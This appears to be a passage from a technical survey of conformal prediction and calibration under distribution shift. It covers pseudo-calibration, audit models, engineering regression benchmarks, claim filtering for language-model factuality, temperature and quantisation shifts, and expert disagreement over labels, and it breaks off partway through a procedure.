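If the clinic has new photographs but no new diagnoses, it could treat the program's own answers as correct and calibrate on those. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse this method, known as pseudo-calibration. They assume that each answer is as common as before and that the inputs belonging to each answer have moved by at most a bounded distance. Coverage is then at least

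1 − α − L − K·ρ,

where L is a measure of the classifier's error on the original data, between 0 and 1, ρ is the average distance that the inputs have moved, and K limits how fast the classifier's scores can change with the input. With an 80% target, an L of 0.1 and a K·ρ of 0.1, the guarantee is 60%.

Calibrating on the program's own answers tends to produce sets that are too small, because the program's own answer always has the lowest score and so the threshold is set too low. With the score in Siahkali et al., each set contains at most one answer (apart from ties), so coverage can't exceed the program's accuracy.

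To fix this, they replace the program's answer with a random one wherever its uncertainty exceeds a cutoff, which raises the threshold. They choose the cutoff using labelled data from before the shift. The table gives some of their results for an 80% target, with the average number of answers per set in brackets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and the shifted images have added noise and an altered appearance.

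| Calibrated on | CIFAR-10, medium shift | CIFAR-10, large shift | MNIST, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from before the shift | 52% (0.9) | 30% (0.8) | 24% (0.4) |
| The program's own answers | 49% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 33% (0.8) |
| Own answers, some replaced at random | 91% (3.8) | 78% (4.8) | 53% (2.3) |
| Correct labels for shifted images | 80% (2.3) | 80% (5.1) | 80% (5.5) |

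Random replacement helped in all three cases, but it gave needlessly large sets in the first and far too little coverage in the last. Siahkali and colleagues prove that random replacement never reduces coverage compared with using the program's own answers, but they don't guarantee that it reaches the target. Users without labels could not tell which of the three cases applied to them.

### What a small labelled sample adds

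A clinic can restore marginal coverage after any shift by calibrating the old model on a random sample of its recent patients. But coverage can still be too low for the patients on whom the model has become unreliable.

Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use part of the new sample to find where the old model fails. They split the labelled cases at random, train a small audit model on the first part to predict whether the old model's answer is right, and calibrate on the second part. Predicting the old model's errors is easier than retraining it, and the audit model can use signals such as the old model's confidence.

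In the simpler version, the audit model corrects the old model's probabilities. If the old model classifies a lesion as benign with 95% confidence but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this is right, the corrected probabilities are 60% for benign and 40% for malignant. The ordinary conformal rule then uses these probabilities, and marginal coverage holds even if the audit model is poor.

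The second version groups cases by the audit model's output, for instance above and below 70%, and uses the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès to guarantee coverage in each group. Users would prefer a guarantee for the cases where the old model really is unreliable, but the audit model identifies these imperfectly. Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage in such a group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α)·e/g,

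where g is the group's share of the population and e is the share of the population that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the dividing line. If unreliable cases make up 20% of patients and the audit model misplaces 2%, a 90% target guarantees 79% coverage among them.

The split makes coverage noticeably less consistent when labels are scarce. If a clinic has 200 new cases and uses half for the audit model, it has 100 left for calibration. Its coverage then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 2 if it had calibrated on all 200. The guarantee also assumes that the population has stopped changing. In fraud detection, Zhou and colleagues' main example, criminals keep adapting, so a company would need to repeat the audit or, if it learns the right answers quickly enough, switch to online adjustment.

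## How the methods performed in tests under shift

A company deploying a model often knows too little about a coming shift to correct for it. Tests can show how far a method falls short when the data change in a way it wasn't prepared for. Many comparisons can't show this because they split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which makes the two exchangeable.

### Classifiers of images, text and clicks

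In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertisements, then tested them on data that differed more and more from the training data. They distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as adding noise or blur, at five strengths. For advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the recorded categories with random ones. The table gives the upper quartile of expected calibration error (ECE), so a quarter of the shifted test sets had a larger error.

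| | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 28.8% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.0% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.4% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 11.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted photographs, but its error grew with the distortion, because a temperature chosen on clear images leaves the network overconfident on blurred ones. It did worse than no correction on advertisements. Ensembles did best on photographs and newsgroup posts, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. But on DNA sequences that included bacteria absent from training, even the ensemble was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

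A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. But training ten networks takes ten times as much computation as training one, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends giving each method the same amount of computation when comparing them.

Later studies tested methods on shifts that occur in practice, such as photos from wildlife cameras in new places. On such data, *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of image networks were more accurate and usually less overconfident than single networks. On two text tasks, however, ensembles of a small pretrained language model brought no benefit. The researchers suspect the members stayed too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation,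 since their image ensembles also started from shared weights and did help.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks for eight tasks, including reading mammograms from unfamiliar scanners. Ensembles of networks adapted from large pretrained models were the best calibrated. For single networks, adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration images improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary images, probably because it lowered the network's confidence on everything. In ensembles, adding these pictures often worsened calibration under shift too.

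*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for satellite images. Temperature scaling left the ECE on cloudy images at about 0.40. Replacing the network's last layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

Conformal classifiers also lose coverage, sometimes after a very small change. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated on ImageNet and tested on new photographs that other researchers had collected to match it as closely as possible. With a 99% target, one network's coverage fell to 97%, even though its average prediction set grew from 32 classes to 51. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that the split method's coverage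 falls steadily as ImageNet photographs become more distorted. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), coverage fell by about 10% on images from new wildlife cameras.

Weighting by an estimated density ratio may correct only part of the coverage error caused by shift. For cell images from new laboratory experiments, *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (2025) reports that coverage was off target by an average of 5.4 percentage points with the split method and 4.0 with estimated weights. A new method that does not directly estimate the ratio was off by 1.6 points.

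Not every shift reduces coverage. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), coverage held up when a toxic-comment classifier was applied to different demographic groups and when a product-rating model was applied to new reviewers. The study had predicted this because neither model relied heavily on a few inputs.

### Seven engineering datasets

The most systematic test for numerical answers is by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They compared 12 methods from five families on seven public datasets, with a target of 95% coverage. For each dataset they chose a way in which engineers might really go beyond their data, and tested three levels of shift:

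- **No shift.** A random split separates training from test cases.
- **Soft shift.** Test cases tend to have higher values of some variable, such as air temperature at a power plant, but the training data cover the same range.
- **Hard shift.** Training stops at a cut-off and every test case lies beyond it. For example, a model learns from concrete up to 28 days old and predicts the strength of older concrete.

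Five datasets follow this pattern under hard shift: concrete, the heating of buildings, a power plant, the resistance of yacht hulls and a ship's gas turbine. The other two have a conditional shift. In one, a model predicts how long jet engines will last when some have a kind of fault absent from training. In the other, engineers calibrate a cheap air-quality sensor before December and use it through the winter.

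Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on training data alone, as an engineer would have to before deployment, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. The table shows coverage averaged over the datasets. Where a family has several methods, it gives the range across them. "Worst group" is coverage in the worst-covered part of the test data, such as concrete in one age band.

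| Family (number of methods) | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst group | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian (3) | 93–96% | 87–93% | 79–85% | 54–70% |
| Deep ensemble (1) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Boosted trees that predict a normal distribution (1) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |
| Quantile models (3) | 81–93% | 81–92% | 72–87% | 46–55% |
| Conformal, always answering (3) | 96% | 89–94% | 79–90% | 48–75% |
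| Weighted conformal, answered cases only (1) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% |

Without shift, every conformal method had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always return a finite interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Coverage depended more on the kind of shift than on the method. Those 11 methods averaged 46% coverage on the five datasets where the test cases lay outside the training range and 81% on the two with conditional shift.

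Coverage tended to fall more where prediction error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across methods and datasets. The typical error grew 1.4-fold on the power-plant data and 70-fold on the yacht data. An engineer who gets a few new labels can therefore use rising errors as a warning that coverage may have fallen.

### Why intervals fail outside the training range

A regression tree divides the inputs at cut-offs and gives the same answer to every input in the same final region. Beyond the last cut-off, its prediction is constant, and so is any interval built from it. In the heating data, the training buildings had glazing of up to 25%. For buildings with 40%, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the same as at 25%, but the actual average was 25.4. For every tree-based method that always gave an answer, the intervals contained the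 actual value for only 2% to 4% of these buildings, and for none of the yachts that went faster than those in the training data.

Conformal calibration didn't help the tree-based models, because it adjusts their intervals by an amount learned from buildings where their predictions were accurate. Under hard shift, split conformal prediction had the lowest prediction error of the 11 methods but only 48% coverage.

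Gaussian processes widen their intervals away from the training data, so they had the highest coverage of the methods that always answer, but also the widest intervals. With the standard kernel described earlier, the intervals for the ship's turbine covered every case but were twice as wide as the full range of answers in the dataset. A different kernel, which Lawal and colleagues selected by testing on training data, reduced coverage to 80% and interval width to 1.4 times the full range. On the heating data, the same kind of change raised coverage from 8% to 48%.

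An engineer can't tell from the training data which kernel will do better outside the range of that data. Tuning in general has the same problem. Tuned settings beat the defaults in 59% of comparisons without shift and 58% under soft shift, but only 49% under hard shift.

Deep ensembles gave wider intervals to cases with larger errors, because their networks disagreed more on those cases. The median rank correlation between interval width and error was 0.65 under hard shift. But the intervals were too narrow and covered only 60% of cases. If errors were normally distributed and every interval were too narrow by the same factor, making the intervals 2.3 times as wide would restore 95% coverage. The right factor has to be estimated from labelled cases after the shift, however, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted on training data would work.

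In winter, the same readings from the air-quality sensor came to mean something different. For any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the earlier range, so there was little to make a Gaussian process widen its intervals. In one run, tests on held-out hours from before December showed no sign of a problem, with coverage of at least 93%, but monthly coverage was between 69% and 74% from December to March. Conformalised quantile regression did better, at 86% to 93%.

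### Abstention by weighted conformal prediction

Lawal and colleagues count an infinite interval as abstention. Under hard shift, the weighted method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets where the test cases lay outside the training range. Abstaining is the right response in those five datasets, since no finite interval there has a guarantee.

The method answered 3% of the concrete cases and covered 67% of those. The 67% is imprecise because it comes from only about eight answers in each of five runs, but it is far below 95%. The method could answer these cases only because it estimated a finite density ratio where the correct one is infinite. On the engine data, where the shift was conditional, it answered 63% of the cases and covered 97% of those, though no theorem guaranteed that coverage.

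Under soft shift the method kept its coverage, but abstained on 26% of concrete cases, 54% of buildings and 76% of yachts. Errors in estimating the weights do not seem to explain these abstentions. Lawal and colleagues knew the exact weights for six datasets because they had created the soft shift themselves. With exact weights the method abstained on 28% of cases, slightly more than the 26% with estimated weights.

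Exact weights don't help because they are also very unequal. With a 95% target, the interval is infinite whenever the new case's weight exceeds 1/19 of the calibration cases' total. In this experiment the correct weight is proportional to exp(1.5z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the shifted variable exceeds its mean. If that variable is normally distributed and there are 100 calibration cases, the interval is infinite when z is above about 1.1, as it is for about 24% of the shifted test cases. With 400 calibration cases, the share falls to about 4%. On the concrete dataset, the exact weights gave an effective sample size of 28, while the estimated weights, which were more even, gave 38.

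Errors in estimating the weights can make the method abstain even when there is no shift. The correct weights are then all equal, and with equal weights, the roughly 30 calibration cases in the yacht data are enough for a finite interval at a 95% target. But the estimated weights were unequal, so the method abstained on 31% of the yachts.

Another option is to abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tested this on images with a coverage target of 90%. For artificial pictures of cells, rejecting almost half of the images raised coverage from 54% to 89%. For ultrasound images of the heart, rejecting 29% raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. The researchers could not explain why abstaining worked so much better on artificial images.

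### Repeated measurements of one engine

Coverage can also fall without any shift if developers choose the calibration cases badly. The jet-engine data contain one row for each operating cycle of each engine. Lawal and colleagues normally kept each engine's rows together, so no engine appeared in both the training and calibration sets. They then repeated the test with calibration rows drawn at random from all the training rows, so both sets contained cycles from the same engine.

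On new engines with no shift, this cut the coverage of split conformal prediction from 96% to 90%. The other conformal methods lost between 1 and 5 percentage points. Lawal and colleagues also grouped cases by how much life the engine had left, and the split method's coverage in the worst group fell from 90% to 78%. Its intervals were 24% narrower, so they looked more precise.

The model had been trained on other cycles from the calibration engines, so its errors on them were smaller than on a new engine, which made the threshold too low. A hospital with several photographs of each patient would have the same problem if it split its data by photograph.

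Keeping each engine's cycles together removes this bias, but the rank argument still doesn't fully hold because cycles from the same engine are not exchangeable with those from a new one. If the engines are exchangeable, the argument would hold with a single score per engine, such as its largest error in any cycle. Archambault's method takes this approach with radiotherapy patients.

### How far the results generalise

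Lawal and colleagues used small tabular datasets, with at most 3,000 training cases and 15 input variables. Three of the seven datasets come from simulators and one from tests in a towing tank, and only the air-quality data record a real deployment over time. Gustafsson and colleagues also found a loss of coverage with larger datasets, training networks on 6,592 to 20,614 images per dataset. All five methods that gave a prediction for every input, including conformal prediction and ensembles, fell short of the 90% coverage target on all six real-world datasets. Most covered only 55% to 70% when estimating the area of cell nuclei in tissue from another hospital.

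It is less clear whether some methods are better than others under hard shift. On each dataset, Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 methods that always answer, using the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. The methods' average ranks did not differ significantly (Friedman test, p = 0.63).

With only seven datasets, this test can miss large differences. The average ranks ran from 4.4 for quantile regression forests to 7.9 for the boosted trees that predict a normal distribution, a gap of 3.5 places. The usual follow-up test for a pair of methods would require a gap of about 5.7 for the difference to be significant. The five repetitions don't solve this problem, because they reuse the same seven datasets. Seven datasets are too few to identify a best method, so engineers can't conclude from this result that the choice doesn't matter.

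## Factual claims made by language models

A prediction set can be an interval for a yacht's resistance or a short list of labels for a photograph, but free text has no ready list of candidate answers. Correct replies to "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" range from "Kentucky" to a full page about Sinking Spring Farm. A conformal method would have to score every possible string of words and return all those that pass, and that set would be too large for anyone to compute or read.

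*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) treats each statement as representing the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky". A statement is correct exactly when its set contains the full truth, so correctness becomes a form of coverage. Vaguer statements have larger sets, so a program can raise its coverage by giving less specific answers.

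### Deleting doubtful claims

In practice, saying less means deleting claims:

1. Let the model answer n calibration questions, and split each answer into short claims that a person can check separately.
2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be true.
3. Label each claim true or false by comparing it with a reference.
4. For each answer, find the lowest safe threshold, above which every claim is true. This is the highest score of any false claim, or the lowest possible score if the answer has no false claims.
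5. Let q be the k-th smallest of these n thresholds, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before.
6. For a new question, delete every claim that does not score above q and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose a model writes five claims about Marie Curie.

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.70 | No (1867) |
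| She and her husband discovered polonium | 0.60 | Yes |
| Her husband died in a street accident | 0.40 | Yes |

If the table describes a calibration answer, that answer's lowest safe threshold is 0.70. Now suppose it describes a new answer, so nobody knows the last column. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the program uses the 90th smallest threshold, say 0.80. It keeps the first two claims and deletes the wrong year, along with two true claims.

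The proof is the rank argument for split conformal prediction, with the lowest safe threshold as the nonconformity score. If the questions are exchangeable, the new answer's lowest safe threshold is at most q with probability at least 90%, and every surviving claim is then true. The guarantee is

P(every claim in the filtered answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee applies to the whole filtered answer, on average over questions and calibration sets. It therefore doesn't give the probability that a particular claim is true or that the answer to a particular question is free of errors. It also assumes that merging the remaining claims into an answer neither adds nor removes any.

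*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for answers about images, instead bounds the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. If it kept ten claims in every answer and one of the ten was false, this share would be 10%, but every answer would contain an error.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4 with 50 biographies, 50 Google queries and 50 mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. The share of biographies without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80% when the filter removed about half of the claims. For the Google queries, the share of correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points when it removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth.

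They also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on 25 answers and testing on the other 25. Correctness averaged close to the target, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, roughly as expected with so few answers. Some later tests are hardly larger. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 60 questions, which require facts from several documents. Even calibrating on all 60 would leave a standard deviation of about 4 points at a 90% target.

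How much the filter deletes depends on the model. If at least 90 of 99 calibration answers contain no false claim, the threshold for a 90% target is the lowest possible score and the filter deletes almost nothing. The filter would probably delete fewer claims from a current frontier model than from GPT-4, which is now old, unless the newer model's remaining errors get higher scores.

### How to score a claim

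As with prediction sets, a poor score leaves the guarantee intact, but here it makes the filter delete true claims along with false ones. Three kinds of score are common:

- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question five more times, and the score is the number of answers that contain the claim. Invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. A mistake that the model makes every time still gets a high score.
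- **Stated confidence.** A language model reads the claim and writes down a number for how likely it is to be true.
- **Entailment.** A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another compares the claim with a source document. The score measures agreement with the source, which may itself be wrong.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, compared stated confidence with entailment for models that receive a source text with each question. They used biographies of 601 people with Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 Google queries. The stated confidence came from models in four open families (Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss), with 135 million to 117 billion parameters.

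Numerical confidence scores worked better than yes-or-no answers, and averaging several responses helped. Larger models did not reliably give better scores; for example, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters matched or beat stated confidence, and the researchers estimate that it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b for the same amount of text. On mathematics problems, stated confidence let the filter keep more true claims.

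These results depend on labels from another language model, gpt-5-nano. On a sample of 200 claims, its labels agreed with those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other (73.0%). The guarantee applies to gpt-5-nano's labels, so a guarantee about whether the claims are true would need a correction for its errors.

Scoring claims one at a time causes problems when they depend on each other. If the filter deletes the third step of a proof, the fourth may be true but no longer be supported by the remaining steps. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph of which claims follow from which, so that the filtered answer keeps the support for each remaining step. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the correct graph may be unavailable in practice. *Conformal Language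 Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deletion by sampling whole answers whose claims score highly. At the same target, these answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended strongly on each other.

### Guarantees by topic and by question

The filter can work well on average across questions but badly on some topics. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects probably appeared rarely in the model's training data. To correct this, they apply the method for overlapping groups described earlier, grouping questions by features such as topic.

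Gradient descent also improves the score by finding the weighted combination of four scores that lets the filter keep the most claims while still meeting the group guarantees. On medical questions with a 90% target, the filter kept 39% of claims with the combined score, compared with 24% with repeated sampling alone.

Keeping 39% of the claims still leaves little of an answer, so Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary between questions. For each question, their method chooses a probability at which about 70% or more of the claims should be kept. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left it almost intact.

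These varying probabilities are calibrated within groups. For example, among questions on one topic with stated probabilities between 60% and 70%, the share of answers without a false claim equals the average stated probability (again averaging over calibration sets). In the medical test, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The nearly complete vaccine answer has roughly a 37% chance of containing something false, and a patient reading it would not know which part.

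### Several answers, or none

A program can also sample several complete answers, rather than filter one, and calibrate how many to return so that the set contains a correct answer with a chosen probability. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *C-GRPO* that coverage can't exceed the share of questions with at least one correct sample. If 20 samples include a correct answer for 85% of questions, no threshold on these samples can give 90% coverage. They use such sets to decide how many answers to sample during training, and therefore set the permitted error rate 5 percentage points above the share of questions that the model fails, which would mean a coverage target of 80% in this example.

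Conformal abstention accepts or rejects an answer as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fact-checking methods, describes it as turning uncertainty into a calibrated refusal. The procedure described earlier for bounding the error rate among accepted answers also works for text if someone can mark each calibration answer right or wrong. Abstention suits short answers better than long ones, because deleting one doubtful date from a long answer keeps more information than rejecting the whole answer.

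Claim filtering can also result in abstention, when no claim scores above the threshold. The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claim. Suppose 90 of every 100 filtered answers contain no false claim, but 60 are empty. Then 30 of the 40 non-empty answers, or 75%, contain no false claim. If 80 were empty, the figure would be 10 of 20, or 50%.

Chen and colleagues report the share of answers that are not empty after filtering, and the share of those that contain no false claims. They also check whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, since a filtered answer can be true and still leave out what was asked. With high targets, the filter kept few true claims whichever score they used.

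### Calibration on another model's claims

Developers who switch language models might want to reuse their existing labelled claims. Chen and colleagues tested this by calibrating on GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand, then filtering answers from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M). The share of answers without false claims often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the shortfall was large on mathematics problems. Filtering with some entailment scores met the target for Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and it missed the target for the other two models. The small models' claims were labelled by gpt-5-nano rather than by people, so different labelling standards may explain part of the shortfall.

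In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. They had gpt-5-nano write the false claims and kept only those the model judged it might have produced itself. Correctness fell sharply as the share of false claims grew, and on mathematics problems it fell rapidly even at 10%.

A guarantee for whole answers is especially fragile here. Suppose the scores do not separate distractors from true claims at all, and a filtered answer keeps five claims. If 10% of the claims are distractors, the probability that the answer contains none is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If 25% are distractors, the probability is 24%.

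Adding the same share of distractors to the calibration answers made them exchangeable with the test answers again, which brought correctness back to the target. But it also raised the threshold so much that many more answers were empty. When the calibration answers contained too few distractors, correctness stayed below the target.

### Changed settings in the same model

Coverage can fall even when the model and the questions stay the same. Companies often change a model's temperature. They also store its weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantisation). Both change the probabilities from which the program computes nonconformity scores.

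If a model gives three possible answers raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19% at a temperature of 2, and 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. If calibration at a temperature of 2 sets the threshold for inclusion at 25%, the prediction set contains the top two answers. At 0.5, the same threshold admits only the top answer, so the change in temperature causes a miss whenever the second answer is right.

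Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect in eight small language models with up to about seven billion parameters. They tested 12 settings, combining four temperatures with three levels of numerical precision. The table shows the average results for the eight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit weights. The coverage target was 90%.

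| Calibration | Coverage | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|
| At the deployed settings | 90.2% | 7.1 |
| At other settings, on average | 63.9% | 4.0 |
| At the worst other setting for each model | 50.8% | 2.6 |
| On all settings pooled | 68.6% | 4.4 |
| Maximum threshold | 91.9% | 7.5 |
| Latent-robust | 97.1% | 8.6 |

The lowest coverage for a single model was 44.3%. Coverage fell less on the other three datasets, and sometimes rose. For one model that sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, coverage averaged 94.6% with calibration at other settings and 90.8% with calibration at the deployed settings.

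The last two rows of the table show conservative methods for a company that does not know which settings will be in use. Maximum-threshold calibration computes a threshold for each of the 12 settings and always applies the largest, which guarantees the target coverage under all of them. Latent-robust calibration first narrows down the possible settings. It applies all 12 thresholds to the new question, and a classifier uses the sizes of the resulting sets to list the plausible settings. The method then applies the largest threshold among those. Because the list may omit the actual setting, the method allows 5% for that error and 5% for a miss, so the individual thresholds have to be stricter. On MMLU-Pro, the effect of the stricter thresholds outweighed the benefit of ruling out some settings.

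In the table, maximum-threshold calibration enlarges the prediction sets only slightly, because a temperature of 0.5 already needs nearly the largest threshold. It can enlarge them much more in other settings. For Gemma-2-2B on the encyclopedia entries, it increased the average set from 3.5 classes to 6.0, and latent-robust calibration increased it to 10.8 of the 14 classes.

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either temperature or quantisation alone is enough to cause the problem. Their averages don't show this for quantisation, because the calibration settings they average over also differ in temperature.

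When a language model's settings change, a company that knows the new settings can recalibrate for multiple-choice questions without new labels. The correct answers do not depend on the settings, so the company can rerun the calibration questions under the new settings and compute a new threshold. With free text, different settings produce different claims, which someone has to label.

### Questions from another subject

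A change of subject is harder to correct for, because the company may have no labelled questions on the new subject. The weighted conformal rule needs a density ratio, which is very hard to estimate for raw text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use an existing language model to convert each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then use a classifier to estimate the ratio from these numbers.

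They also change the weighted rule by replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight of any calibration question. Without this change, a question unlike any in the calibration set would normally get such a large weight that its prediction set contained every answer. With a 90% target, their formulas imply that the threshold is always finite if the effective sample size is at least 81 and never finite if it is below 9. The change loses the exact guarantee for covariate shift. Their lower bound on coverage is 90% minus a term for how much the scores differ between subjects, and nobody can measure that term without labels from the new subject.

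The test used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. It covered 16 open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. With ordinary calibration, coverage fell short of the 90% target in more than half of the pairs for several models. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model, though it did not bring every pair up to 90%, and it increased the average set size only modestly. It helped most where coverage had been lowest and made little difference where coverage was already adequate, so it does more than enlarge every set.

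The method needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. Lin and colleagues compared it mainly with ordinary calibration rather than other corrections for shift, and they have not tested it on free text.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied abstention under similar changes for language models that choose from a list of options. The changes included new topics, different frequencies of the correct options, and requests that no option fits. They set the abstention threshold with Learn then Test, aiming for 90% confidence that the error rate among answered questions is at most 10%. The error rate exceeded 10% in three to five of 27 tests when they used a learned score that combined several signs of uncertainty, and in five to 15 when they used the model's highest probability as the score.

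Without any shift, 90% confidence would allow the true error rate to exceed the limit in about 2.7 of 27 cases, so the learned score came close to meeting the guarantee. Saeed and colleagues stress that no guarantee applies to shifts absent from the calibration data. They also tried answering whenever a conformal prediction set contains exactly one option, a rule that Mehrtens and colleagues criticise. With this rule, the error rate exceeded 10% in nine to 14 tests.

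### Long tasks

An agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task in many steps, can make a mistake early on and build on it. Good calibration at each step is not enough to determine how likely the whole run is to be free of errors, because that also depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a correctly stated 99% probability of being right. If errors are independent, the probability of an error-free run is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, it is 99%, and if no run contains more than one error, it is 50%.

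Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, examined runs of up to 50 steps by four models and found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages. They recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a run.

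Conformal guarantees for single predictions do not automatically extend to a sequence of steps (*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, 2026). With the Bonferroni correction, 90% coverage across a whole run of 50 steps requires 99.8% coverage at each step, and therefore at least 499 calibration cases per step. The correction is stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together, as they do if the steps share inputs and a model.

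Scoring each run by its highest score at any step would avoid the correction, as in Archambault's method for radiotherapy patients. Nine labelled runs would then be enough for a finite threshold at a 90% target, although coverage would vary widely between calibration sets that small. The runs would have to be exchangeable. They might not be if the program uses the threshold to stop or redirect the agent, because later steps would then differ from those in the calibration runs.

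## When experts disagree about the right answer

The guarantees so far treat the label of a calibration case as the right answer. In medicine the label is often an opinion, because finding out what a patient really has would take invasive or expensive tests.

Suppose ten dermatologists look at a photograph of a rash. Six say eczema and four say psoriasis, so a majority vote gives eczema. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, point out that this patient gets the same kind of label as one on whom all ten agreed. A prediction set that contains only eczema counts as correct, although four of the ten experts would call it wrong. If every patient were like this one, sets containing only the majority label would cover that label 100% of the time, but would contain a randomly chosen expert's answer only 60% of the time.

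The vote also depends on who was asked. If 60% of all dermatologists would say eczema and the rest would say psoriasis, the majority of a random panel of five will choose psoriasis 32% of the time, and two such panels will disagree 43% of the time.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, David Stutz and colleagues replace the voted label with an aggregated distribution, which gives each answer a share of the experts' opinion. For the rash, the distribution is 60% eczema and 40% psoriasis.

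Dermatologists often rank several diagnoses instead of naming one. A first-place diagnosis gets 1 point, second place gets ½ and third place gets ⅓, and tied diagnoses split the points for their place. Suppose one dermatologist puts eczema first and ties psoriasis with contact dermatitis for second, while another puts psoriasis first and eczema second. Eczema gets 1.5 points, psoriasis 1.25 and contact dermatitis 0.25, or 50%, 42% and 8% of the total.

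The aim is now for the set to contain a label drawn from this distribution with probability 1 − α. Monte Carlo conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Compute the aggregated distribution for each of the n calibration patients.
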